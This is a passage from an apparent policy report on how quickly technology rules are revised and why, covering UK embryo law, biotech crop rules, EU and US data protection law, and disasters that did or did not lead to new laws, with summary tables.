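Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license fertility clinics and embryo research. The act allows researchers to keep an embryo for up to 14 days or until the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is the first sign of the body's axis, and an embryo can normally no longer split into twins after it forms. The limit came from a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984 and wanted a line that everyone could check.

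Parliament made some parts of the act easier to change than others. It listed five purposes for which the HFEA could license research, such as treating infertility, and let ministers add more by regulation. Each House votes once on such regulations and can accept or reject them but not amend them. Ministers can't change the 14-day limit this way. Changing it takes a new act, which has to pass through several stages in each House and uses some of the government's limited parliamentary time.

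Scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells in 1998 and hoped to use them against diseases unrelated to infertility. British ministers drafted regulations to add research on serious disease to the list of permitted purposes for embryo research. The Commons approved the regulations by 366 votes to 174 in December 2000, and they took effect the next month.

In late 2001 the High Court ruled that Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 did not cover embryos made by cloning, because its definition of an embryo assumed fertilisation. Parliament banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman 19 days later. In 2008 it updated the whole act. The revision allowed researchers to make embryos that combined human and animal material, under the same 14-day limit as human embryos.

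The 2008 act also let ministers permit mitochondrial donation by regulation. Some women carry faults in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and pass severe diseases to their children. Doctors can avoid this by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child inherits a small amount of the donor's DNA, so critics spoke of babies with three parents. After several scientific reviews and a public consultation, the Commons approved the regulations by 382 to 128 in February 2015, and the Lords approved them soon after.

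For its first 25 years the 14-day limit had little practical effect, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 to 13 days. The limit's text is the same, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* explains that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the technology fails.

In 2023 the HFEA published proposals for reforming the whole act, and it has since recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to keep embryos for up to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, has complained of a mismatch between the law and the science (*HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*). Most participants in a 70-person public dialogue supported some change to the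 14-day limit, though they had spent 15 hours on the subject, partly with scientists (BBC Science Focus, *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*). The campaign group Right To Life UK opposes any extension (*HFEA propose removal of 14-day limit for experimenting on human embryos*). The Nuffield Council, an independent ethics body, has been reviewing the limit, and HFEA (2026) expected the council's report in the autumn.

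Parliament amended the 1990 act in 1992, when it turned out that the act's secrecy rules stopped clinics from telling a patient's own doctor about her treatment, and overhauled it in 2008. An article on PoliticsHome says that Parliament has updated the act only once, which is true if only the 2008 overhaul counts.

### Expert control and public division

The NIH guidelines are the best evidence that rules change faster when experts are allowed to change them. The same agency and much the same committee took two and a half years to make the first revision, then made one every few months. The procedure they added in December 1978 probably explains much of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because the evidence on E. coli K-12 arrived and public alarm faded over the same period.

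Rules controlled by experts can still be slow to change. Specialists at the US agriculture department could revise their biotech crop rule without a vote in Congress, but they didn't replace its plant-pest test until 2020. Because the rule was a regulation, each attempt to change it had to go through notice and comment and could be struck down in court, as the 2020 rule was. NIH, by contrast, could change its guidelines after 30 days' notice and a public meeting.

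Legal procedure is a better guide than public division to how quickly these rules are revised. Religious and anti-abortion groups fought the stem cell and mitochondrial regulations as hard as many of them now oppose a 28-day limit, and Parliament approved both by large majorities. It allowed stem cell research little more than two years after scientists first grew the cells, but it has not voted on extending the 14-day limit, which researchers came close to reaching more than ten years ago. Ministers can add a research purpose with one vote in each House, but they need an act to change the limit.

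Disagreement may still matter earlier, when legislators decide where to put a rule. The 14-day limit reassured people who distrusted embryo research, and it would have reassured them less if a minister could have changed it. So Parliament had good reason in 1990 to make the most disputed provision the hardest to change. Four histories are too few to separate the effects of disagreement and procedure.

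In Europe, disagreement led to repeated revisions. The laws of 2001 and 2003 were stricter than those they replaced, and the 2015 opt-out gave national governments more room to refuse genetically modified crops. Loosening the rules took much longer. Disasters and expiry dates, which prompt revision in other fields, played little part in any of these changes. Biotechnology has had nothing like the mass poisonings that led to American drug safety laws, and none of these rules expires on a schedule, as the American laws on drug review fees do every five years.

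### When each rule first changed

Biotechnology rules were usually first amended within a few years, and the amendment left the central provision unchanged, as with telephones and cars. The table therefore lists some of the central provisions separately.

| Rule | Adopted | First substantive amendment | Years between | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines (US) | June 1976 | December 1978 | 2.5 | Evidence that the usual laboratory bacterium was harmless |
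| Agriculture department's crop rule (US) | June 1987 | April 1988 | 0.8 | Low risk of moving genes in laboratory microbes |
| Plant-pest test in that rule (US) | June 1987 | May 2020; restored by vacatur in December 2024 | 32.9 | New methods that the test missed |
| Replacement crop rule (US) | May 2020 | December 2024 (vacatur) | 4.5 | Lawsuit by farm and public-interest groups |
| First directive on modified organisms (EU) | April 1990 | April 1994 | 4.0 | Experience with modified plants |
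| Second directive on modified organisms (EU) | March 2001 | September 2003 | 2.5 | Governments' demands for labelling during the approval freeze |
| Treatment of gene-edited plants (EU) | March 2001 | June 2026 | 25.3 | 2018 court ruling, then pressure from farmers and breeders |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (UK) | November 1990 | July 1992 | 1.7 | Secrecy rules that kept patients' own doctors uninformed |
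| Permitted research purposes in that act (UK) | November 1990 | January 2001 | 10.2 | Discovery of human embryonic stem cells |
| 14-day limit in that act (UK) | November 1990 | None by December 2026 | More than 36 | Regulator has recommended 28 days |

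## How often have data protection rules been revised, and what prompted it?

The European Union kept its first general data protection law for more than 20 years, but its top court has struck down two of the three decisions that let companies send personal data freely to the United States. The time before revision varies even more among American privacy rules. Congress has not changed a 1986 provision on stored email, while California amended its privacy act within three months of passing it.

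Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. European governments began writing it in the 1970s, when computers made such information easy to store and combine. The main European laws are not written for a particular machine or service, so regulators and courts can apply them to products invented later. American privacy laws more often deal with one technology or one group of users.

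### From the 1995 directive to the GDPR

The EU adopted the Data Protection Directive in October 1995. It gave people the right to see the data organisations held on them, limited the use of data to stated purposes and required every country to have an independent supervisor. Member states had three years to write these rules into national law. Several were late, and France did not update its law until August 2004.

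The directive required the Commission to report by October 2001 on how the directive was working. The report came out in May 2003 and recommended no amendment, because most countries had little experience of the new rules. The only change to the text that year concerned the committee of national officials that assists the Commission, so it does not count as substantive.

By the end of the 2000s there were three main reasons to replace the directive. Each country had implemented it differently, so a company working across the EU had to follow 27 national laws. The Commission estimated that a single law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year. Social networks and online advertising had also made the collection of personal data far more common than in 1995. The Lisbon Treaty, in force from December 2009, gave the EU a specific power to legislate on data protection and made its Charter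 of Fundamental Rights binding.

The Commission began consulting in 2009 and proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2016, and it began to apply on 25 May 2018. The negotiations took more than four years, partly because the Commission had proposed a regulation rather than a directive. Governments could have settled awkward points in their own laws under a directive, but they had to agree on the wording of a regulation first. Germany, for example, wanted to keep its own rules for public authorities.

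Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments. Parliament approved its version in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had raised public interest in privacy. The Council took another 15 months to reach a position. Its longest argument was over which national authority should supervise a company operating in many countries. In December 2013 the Council's own lawyers warned that leaving this to the authority where the company had its headquarters could deprive people elsewhere of an effective remedy.

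In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbour decision on data transfers to the United States. The Luxembourg government, which was chairing the Council, said the judgment reinforced the need to adopt the data protection reform quickly, according to Lexgo.lu's *The Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision invalidated by the CJEU*. But the government had already promised to finish the reform by the end of the year, and it did, so the judgment probably made little difference to the timing.

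The Court had meanwhile updated the old directive by interpreting it. In May 2014 it ruled that Google was responsible for the personal data in its search results and had to remove some links on request. The directive did not mention search engines, which were new in 1995, but its definition of personal data, any information about an identified or identifiable person, was broad enough to cover them.

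### Reopening the GDPR

The GDPR requires the Commission to report on it every four years. The 2020 and 2024 reports proposed no amendments. In November 2025 the EU adopted a separate regulation on how national authorities handle cross-border cases. This is an example of layering, because the new regulation did not change the GDPR's text.

The Commission proposed the first wide-ranging amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, after a narrower proposal that May on record-keeping by smaller firms. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the stated aim was to strengthen competitiveness and "radically lighten the regulatory load". The Commission had announced the simplification programme in February 2025, seven months after its scheduled review left the GDPR unchanged. A change in political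 priorities therefore seems to explain the proposal better than the review clause does.

The most disputed amendment concerned the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, data would not count as personal for an organisation that had no realistic way of identifying the people in it, even if another organisation could. Other amendments would make it easier to train AI models on personal data. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer who has brought many privacy cases, called the package a gift to American technology companies. An industry trade association wanted bolder changes, according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Governments disagreed about whether to reopen the GDPR. Slovenia, Estonia and Austria said it needed no amendment for now, while Germany favoured reopening it, according to Stieffatre's *Omnibus simplification package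 marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*.

The Council changed its position on the definition more than once. An early compromise removed several of the proposed changes, though the campaign group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still called for the whole proposal to be rejected. A draft dated 18 June 2026 contained the new definition with an added safeguard, according to a law firm's article published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The Council settled its position on 21 October and kept the existing definition. It supported easier use of personal data for AI training, with safeguards, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

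Negotiations between the institutions can't start until Parliament has a position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, according to *Ranking*, published by Schrems's organisation noyb. In early December 2026 the talks in Parliament were on hold because the largest party group, the centre-right EPP, was divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The GDPR's main provisions have therefore stood for more than ten years.

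### The ePrivacy rules

The EU also has a more specific law, the ePrivacy Directive of July 2002, which protects the confidentiality of calls, messages and devices. It replaced a 1997 directive on privacy in telecoms. The first substantive amendment came in March 2006, after the terrorist bombings in Madrid and London, when a new directive required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's calls and internet connections for between six months and two years. It also exempted those records from the ePrivacy limits. The Court of Justice annulled the 2006 directive in 2014.

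The EU made the best-known change in November 2009, as part of the telecoms reform described earlier. The 2002 text let websites store cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser, as long as users could refuse them. The amendment required users' consent, which led to the cookie banners now found on most European websites.

In January 2017 the European Commission proposed to replace the ePrivacy Directive with a regulation that would apply from the same day as the GDPR. Parliament was ready to negotiate that October, but governments took until February 2021 to agree on a position. They disagreed about advertising, how far companies could reuse data on calls and messages, and whether to let police demand the storage of such data. Negotiations then stalled. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, because it expected no agreement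 and the text was out of date.

In the meantime, the ePrivacy Directive had come to cover messaging apps. It takes its definition of a communications service from general telecoms law, and the Electronic Communications Code widened that definition to include the apps from December 2020. The EU then had to pass a temporary exception in 2021 so that they could keep scanning voluntarily for images of child abuse.

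The Digital Omnibus now includes some of the changes the failed regulation was meant to make. The Council wants to drop the consent requirement for cookies that a service needs, that measure its audience or that keep a device secure. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) expects fewer cookie banners if the Council's changes are adopted, but not far fewer.

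Courts also continue to adjust the rules. Belgium passed a law in 2022 on how long telecoms companies must keep traffic and location data, and opponents challenged it under the 2002 directive. According to CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), an adviser to the Court of Justice proposed in September 2026 that the Court find several of the law's provisions unlawful. He also suggested that countries could require general retention if companies kept the categories of data strictly apart. The Court is free to disagree with him, but if it accepts the second suggestion, it will loosen the limits on retention without a vote by legislators.

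### Data transfers to the United States

Under both the directive and the GDPR, companies may in principle send personal data outside the EU only if the destination protects it adequately. The Commission can decide that a country meets this standard, and companies can then send data there without further safeguards. It has made three such decisions for companies in the United States.

The first, Safe Harbour, dates from 26 July 2000. American companies could join by promising to follow privacy principles. In 2013 Schrems, then a law student, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook, whose European subsidiary is in Ireland. He argued that Snowden's disclosures showed that American law did not protect his data from the intelligence agencies. The regulator rejected the complaint because the Commission had already found the protection adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which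 referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The Court struck down Safe Harbour on 6 October 2015. The scheme bound only the companies that joined it, and they had to ignore its principles whenever these conflicted with American national security requirements. CJEU's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015) explains that the Commission had looked at the scheme itself and had never established that American law gave protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Court also cited Commission statements from November 2013 acknowledging that American agencies had used transferred data beyond what was strictly necessary. The Commission had been renegotiating since then but had left the old decision in force. Without the lawsuit, Safe Harbour would probably have lasted until a replacement was ready.

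The replacement, Privacy Shield, came nine months later, on 12 July 2016. It added an American government official, the Ombudsperson, to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Commission reviewed the arrangement in 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found the protection adequate each time. Schrems had meanwhile reworded his complaint, and on 16 July 2020 the Court struck down Privacy Shield too. The Court held in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland and Maximillian Schrems* (2020) that American surveillance programmes still went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the Ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence services. More than 5,000 American companies relied on Privacy Shield at the time, according to the ACLU's *Top European Court Invalidates U.S.–E.U. Data-Transfer Agreement* (2020).

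The Court upheld the standard contract clauses that companies can use instead, provided companies check the law of the destination country. Many companies used them for the next three years. President Biden limited surveillance by executive order and set up a Data Protection Review Court within the Justice Department. The Commission then adopted the third decision, the Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. The Commission said the new binding safeguards dealt with all the Court's concerns (European Commission's *Data Protection* (2023)).

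Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, sued to annul the framework. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed that October. According to Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he argues that:

- the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make it independent
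- an executive order is not a proper legal basis for a court
- American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority
- the president can secretly add to the permitted purposes of bulk collection

Opponents of the Data Privacy Framework gained another argument on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the companies' promises, and the European Commission's decision refers to the FTC's independent role 259 times, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. In July, European data protection regulators asked the European Commission to review the framework. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials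 on both sides say the ruling has no practical effect on it. By November more than 3,700 organisations were taking part, Latombe was still waiting for a judgment and Schrems had not yet filed the new challenge his team was drafting.

Safe Harbour lasted 15.2 years and Privacy Shield 4.0. This difference is weak evidence about the quality of the two texts, because nobody took Safe Harbour to the Court of Justice for more than a decade, while Privacy Shield faced an experienced opponent and a legal test that the Court had already set out. The Court struck down both mainly because of American surveillance law, which the Commission can't amend, so each new decision has depended on what the US government was willing to offer. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, judged the third framework politically fragile even after it survived its first court challenge.

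### Children, email and California

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in October 1998 and left the details to the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC's rule took effect in April 2000 and requires websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information.

The first amendment postponed a stricter consent requirement. The FTC had allowed websites that used the information only internally to get consent through an exchange of emails, and it planned to require more secure methods from April 2002. Those methods were slow to become available, so the FTC extended the allowance to 2005 and later made it permanent. A review that the statute required ended in 2006 with no other change.

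The FTC usually reviews its rules every ten years, but it began the next review of its children's online privacy rule early, in 2010, because children were using smartphones and social networks. The amended rule took effect in July 2013. It expanded the definition of personal information to include photographs, voice recordings, location data and the identifiers that track a browser across websites. The FTC opened another early review in 2019, received more than 175,000 comments and approved new amendments in January 2025. These require companies to get separate consent before sharing a child's data with most third parties. A new administration's freeze on regulations delayed publication until April, and most companies had until April 2026 to comply.

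The FTC can't change the age limit of 13, because Congress put it in the statute. In July 2024 the Senate passed a bill to protect teenagers up to 16, but the House did not vote on it before the end of that Congress.

The 180-day rule in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is a clear case of drift in a technical detail that only Congress can update. Police needed a warrant to read an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, they needed only a subpoena or a court order that was easier to get than a warrant, usually with notice to the customer. At the time, storage was expensive and people downloaded their messages, so Congress regarded an email left on a server for six months as more or less abandoned. With cheap storage and webmail, millions of people now keep years of correspondence on servers, and the weaker protection for older messages has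 come to cover most of it.

In December 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails of any age. The case concerned Steven Warshak, a seller of herbal supplements whose provider had given investigators about 27,000 of his emails without a warrant. The ruling binds only courts in four states, but the large providers began to demand warrants everywhere. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that there was no principled basis for treating older emails differently.

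The House voted 419 to 0 in April 2016 to remove the distinction, and passed the bill again in 2017. It stalled in the Senate both times. Agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which investigate civil cases and cannot obtain warrants, had objected. The change in practice probably also made the bill less urgent, since its supporters already had most of what they wanted. Congress has amended other parts of the 1986 act several times, including in 2018, when it settled a dispute over data stored abroad.

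California's legislature passed its Consumer Privacy Act on 28 June 2018, about a week after legislators agreed on its text. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter privacy law on the November ballot, and had promised to withdraw it if the legislature acted by that day. Legislators preferred their own act because a ballot initiative would have been much harder to amend. They wrote it so hastily that they corrected it that September, clarifying exemptions for medical and financial data and delaying enforcement. They amended it again in 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2020.

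Mactaggart thought industry lobbying would weaken the act over time, so he wrote another initiative, which voters approved in November 2020 with about 56% in favour. It created a new privacy agency, gave people the right to correct their data and limited the legislature to amendments that further the law's purpose. Legislators have continued to amend the act.

### Britain's four acts

Britain has passed major data protection acts in 1984, 1998, 2018 and 2025, at intervals of 14, 20 and 7 years. EU law required most of what was in the 1998 and 2018 acts.

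The 1984 act came from a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Britain had signed the treaty in 1981, and ministers feared that countries with data protection laws would stop sending data to British companies. The act covered only data processed by computer. Parliament made the first substantive change in 1994, when it became an offence to obtain personal records by deception in order to sell them.

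The UK's Data Protection Act 1998 replaced the 1984 act because the EU's 1995 directive had to become national law by October 1998. The new act also extended protection to some paper files. Two later amendments were domestic choices. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 brought in more of the paper records held by public authorities, and in 2008 Parliament let the regulator impose fines, six months after the tax authority admitted losing discs with the details of 25 million people.

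The GDPR applied directly in Britain from May 2018, so the 2018 act mostly filled in what the regulation left to member states. For example, it let children consent to online services from the age of 13 instead of 16. The act also implemented an EU directive on police data. Britain chose to include rules for the intelligence services itself, since national security is outside EU law.

Before leaving the EU, Britain copied the GDPR into domestic law, with the changes needed to make it work outside the bloc. Ministers made the changes by regulation in February 2019, and they took effect at the end of 2020. The government could then write its own rules, but passing an act took four and a half years. It introduced a first bill in July 2022 and withdrew it the next year. A second bill fell when the prime minister called the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025,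 under a Labour government. It relaxes the limits on automated decisions, waives consent for some cookies and lets organisations use data for listed purposes, such as preventing crime, without weighing each case against people's privacy.

The EU limited even this domestic choice, because British companies can receive personal data freely from Europe only while the Commission considers British law adequate. In 2025 the Commission extended its adequacy decision by six months to assess the new act before renewing it. The final act left out some earlier plans, including one to end the requirement for many organisations to have a data protection officer.

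### When each rule first changed

In the table, the end of a transfer decision counts as its first amendment because the Court struck down both decisions in full. Some central provisions again have their own rows.

| Rule | Adopted | First substantive amendment | Years between | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Directive (EU) | October 1995 | April 2016 (replacement) | 20.5 | Differing national laws, growth of the internet and a new treaty |
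| GDPR, main provisions (EU) | April 2016 | None by December 2026 | More than 10.6 | Amendments proposed in November 2025 to cut costs for business |
| ePrivacy Directive (EU) | July 2002 | March 2006 | 3.7 | Terrorist attacks in Madrid and London |
| Cookie provision in that directive (EU) | July 2002 | November 2009 | 7.4 | Scheduled review of telecoms law |
| Safe Harbour (EU) | July 2000 | October 2015 (struck down) | 15.2 | Lawsuit by Schrems |
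| Privacy Shield (EU) | July 2016 | July 2020 (struck down) | 4.0 | Second case arising from Schrems's complaint |
| Data Privacy Framework (EU) | July 2023 | None by December 2026 | More than 3.4 | Latombe's appeal pending |
| Children's privacy rule (US) | November 1999 | April 2002 (postponement) | 2.5 | Slow arrival of secure ways to get parents' consent |
| Definition of personal information in that rule (US) | November 1999 | January 2013 | 13.2 | Smartphones and social networks |
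| 180-day rule for stored email (US) | October 1986 | None; appeals court ruled against it in December 2010 | 24.1 to the ruling | Warshak's appeal |
| Consumer Privacy Act (California) | June 2018 | September 2018 | 0.2 | Errors from hasty drafting |
| Data Protection Act 1984 (UK) | July 1984 | November 1994 | 10.3 | Trade in records obtained by deception |
| Data Protection Act 1998 (UK) | July 1998 | November 2000 | 2.4 | New freedom of information law |
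| Data Protection Act 2018 (UK) | May 2018 | February 2019 | 0.8 | Departure from the EU |

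## Do accidents and scandals cause rules to be revised?

Accidents and scandals sometimes lead lawmakers to revise a rule, but many famous ones changed no law. Most of the fastest revisions used a bill drafted before the accident. In the four fields covered so far, only two of the 41 entries in the tables above were first substantively amended because of a sudden harm or a scandal: the ePrivacy Directive, after the bombings in Madrid and London, and Section 230's liability shield, after Backpage. The better-known examples come mainly from medicines and transport.

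### Focusing events and policy bursts

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the idea in 1984. He argued that legislators act when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, and that such moments pass quickly. An accident can make legislators recognise a problem and can change the political mood, but it doesn't produce a proposal.

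Thomas Birkland later defined "focusing event" more strictly. The event has to be sudden and uncommon, its harm has to fall on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public have to learn of it at about the same time. Companies and officials then can't prepare their own account before everyone else hears about the problem. The child deaths from airbags fit this definition poorly because they came one or two at a time over several years, but they still led to a revision.

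Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), offered a broader theory in which policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in bursts. Most of the time, a small circle of officials, companies and experts controls an issue that outsiders regard as technical. Once the public starts to see the issue differently, other committees, courts and agencies claim a role, and each new participant attracts more. An accident can start this process, but it can also start without one. Newspaper coverage and congressional hearings had become critical of American nuclear power well before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

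Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues later tested the pattern on US federal budgets. If Congress adjusted spending smoothly as needs changed, yearly percentage changes would roughly follow a bell curve. A standard measure of departure from that curve is kurtosis:

kurtosis = E[(*x* − *μ*)⁴] / *σ*⁴

Here *x* is a yearly change, *μ* the average change and *σ* the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Budget changes have a far higher kurtosis because most are tiny, a few are enormous and moderate ones are scarce. This supports the idea that long periods of stability are interrupted by sudden bursts of change, but it doesn't show what triggers a burst.

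### Testing the theory on disasters

Birkland's *After Disaster* tries to explain how much political attention earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents drew, based on the damage they did, their scope, the media coverage, the groups that spoke up and the tone of what they said. In lecture slides about the work, Birkland showed a series of earthquakes that had led to policy change, but said he knew of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy as much. An organised community of scientists and engineers kept proposals ready for earthquakes, while hurricanes had no comparable group. Birkland's model explains attention, such as congressional hearings, rather than changes to rules.

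The largest comparative project on regulation after disasters is *Policy Shock* (2017), a book of ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) write that they mostly chose crises that were followed by some regulatory change, because they wanted to study how rules change after a crisis, not whether they do. They name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as events that perhaps produced no significant change, and the 1990 programme against acid rain as a change that needed no crisis.

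Because of this choice of cases, the book can't show how often accidents cause revision. Suppose a country has 100 serious accidents and passes 12 safety laws, 10 of them soon after an accident. A historian who starts from the laws finds that 83% followed an accident, while one who starts from the accidents finds that only 10% were soon followed by a law. Most accounts of disaster and reform start from the laws.

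The project does help explain what kind of change follows. In *Recalibrating Risk*, a talk given while the book was in progress, Wiener (2014) lists responses ranging from replacing officials and demanding more disclosure to tightening standards and reorganising agencies. Some are only cosmetic. In a companion talk, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) asked whether the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion was cosmetic. He also estimated that the process often takes a decade or more, because officials have to work out what went wrong and then write and apply the policy.

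A single crisis can also lead to different rules in neighbouring industries. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compared American rules for banks and asset managers between 2008 and 2018. Both industries had been through the same financial crash, but the strictness of the new rules differed between them and over time. He attributes this to regulators' ideas about the purpose of financial regulation and their concerns about reputation. The shared crash makes the design stronger than a single case study.

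### Steamboat boilers

Repeated steamboat accidents led the United States to correct a weak first rule. Early steamboats raced each other for customers, and their boilers often exploded. Congress considered legislation after an explosion in New York harbour in 1824 but passed nothing. On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act 73 days later, in July. President Martin Van Buren had already asked for a law the previous December.

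The 1838 steamboat act required inspections but didn't define a safe boiler, and it required "suitable" lifeboats without specifying a number. Local judges appointed the inspectors, who couldn't have a financial interest in building steamboats. This excluded many of the people who understood them. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, attributes the continuing disasters to the act's vagueness and scattered enforcement.

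On 28 July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* was racing on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats when it caught fire. At least 70 people died. Congress passed a much stricter act 33 days later that required pressure tests for boilers, licences for pilots and engineers, and set numbers of lifeboats. It could move that quickly because it already had a bill and the findings of Alfred Guthrie, an engineer who had inspected some 200 steamboats.

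The short gap is weaker evidence of cause than it looks. Several deadlier wrecks had occurred in the previous five years. If serious wrecks happen at random about once every 60 days, the chance that any given date falls within 33 days of one is

1 − e^(−33/60) ≈ 42%

So even an act that the *Henry Clay* fire did not prompt could easily have passed that soon after a wreck. The location and the victims probably mattered more than the death toll, because the boat burned just outside New York and many of the dead were wealthy and prominent.

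The worst steamboat disaster, the explosion of the *Sultana* near Memphis in April 1865, brought the slowest response. It killed an estimated 1,700 people, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps, while newspapers were still full of President Lincoln's assassination. The boat had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying far more people than it was built for, so existing law had failed mainly because officials didn't enforce it. Nearly six years later, in February 1871, Congress passed an act that created a national inspection service and let inspectors limit passenger numbers. The Coast Guard traces its marine safety work to that act.

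Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that fear of new technology produces brittle laws, and that judges applying general principles of liability usually do better. The 1838 steamboat act fits the first claim. The second is harder to reconcile with the history of steamboats, since passengers could sue careless owners before 1838 and the boilers kept exploding.

### Poisoned medicines

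The standard example of a disaster producing a law is the American drug act of 1938. In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide that its chemist had made with diethylene glycol, a poison. The product killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The existing law, passed in 1906, did not require safety tests. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the company would have broken no law if it had called the product a solution.

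President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, eight months after the first deaths. But Congress had been arguing over a replacement for the 1906 law for about five years. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that most of the disputes were settled by 1937 and the bill had stalled. The poisonings revived the bill and changed its content. After the agriculture secretary reported on the deaths, legislators redrafted it, and the final act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

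Carpenter and Sin (2007) complained in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that political scientists had rarely tested the link between such tragedies and laws. They called the link a "commonplace assertion" and pointed out that a law following a disaster doesn't show how the disaster produced it. To trace the mechanism, they studied the 1938 act using the papers of its sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland; the archives of the FDA and the American Medical Association; and congressional hearings from 1933 to 1935. A close study of one law can separate the role of officials from that of public outrage, but it can't show what usually happens after a poisoning.

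An earlier poisoning under the same 1906 law led to no change in policy and no compensation for the victims, according to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*. In 1930 a Boston firm adulterated "jake", an alcoholic ginger extract that people drank to get round Prohibition, with a nerve-damaging chemical. Thousands were left with partial paralysis and a recognisable limp. A victims' association that put its membership at 30,000 asked the federal government for compensation. Neighbours and even some victims thought those poisoned had brought it on themselves. The poisoning also came before the FDA's allies had a reform bill in Congress.

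The 1962 drug amendments again relied on an existing bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on drug prices in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, which was in trouble by the following summer. In July 1962 the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused thousands of severe birth defects in other countries. President Kennedy signed the amendments in October, 87 days after the article.

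Before 1962 a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected, but afterwards it had to wait for approval. *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that Congress also made companies prove that their drugs worked, although nobody had questioned whether thalidomide did. That requirement came out of Kefauver's earlier work. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* recounts that Britain, where many mothers had taken thalidomide, responded with a committee on drug safety and a "yellow card" system through which doctors report side effects.

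### Radio, tyres and personal data

When the *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912, a ship close enough to help missed the distress calls because its only radio operator had gone to bed. In July Congress required larger passenger ships to keep a constant radio watch. The Radio Act followed on 13 August, just under four months after the sinking. It required stations and operators to have licences and moved amateurs to short wavelengths, which people then thought nearly useless. The US Navy had complained about amateur interference for years, and the Senate had approved an international radio treaty in April, before the sinking.

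Congress acted even faster in the Firestone case, although no bill was already pending. In 2000 investigators linked failing Firestone tyres, mostly on Ford Explorers, to a growing number of fatal crashes. The company announced a recall on 9 August, and President Clinton signed the TREAD Act 84 days later. The act required manufacturers to give NHTSA, the car safety agency, early information about possible defects, including recalls abroad. Congress left much of the technical work to NHTSA and ordered a rule on warnings of low tyre pressure within a year, but the agency did not issue one until 2002. A court vacated that rule in 2003, and NHTSA issued a replacement in 2005.

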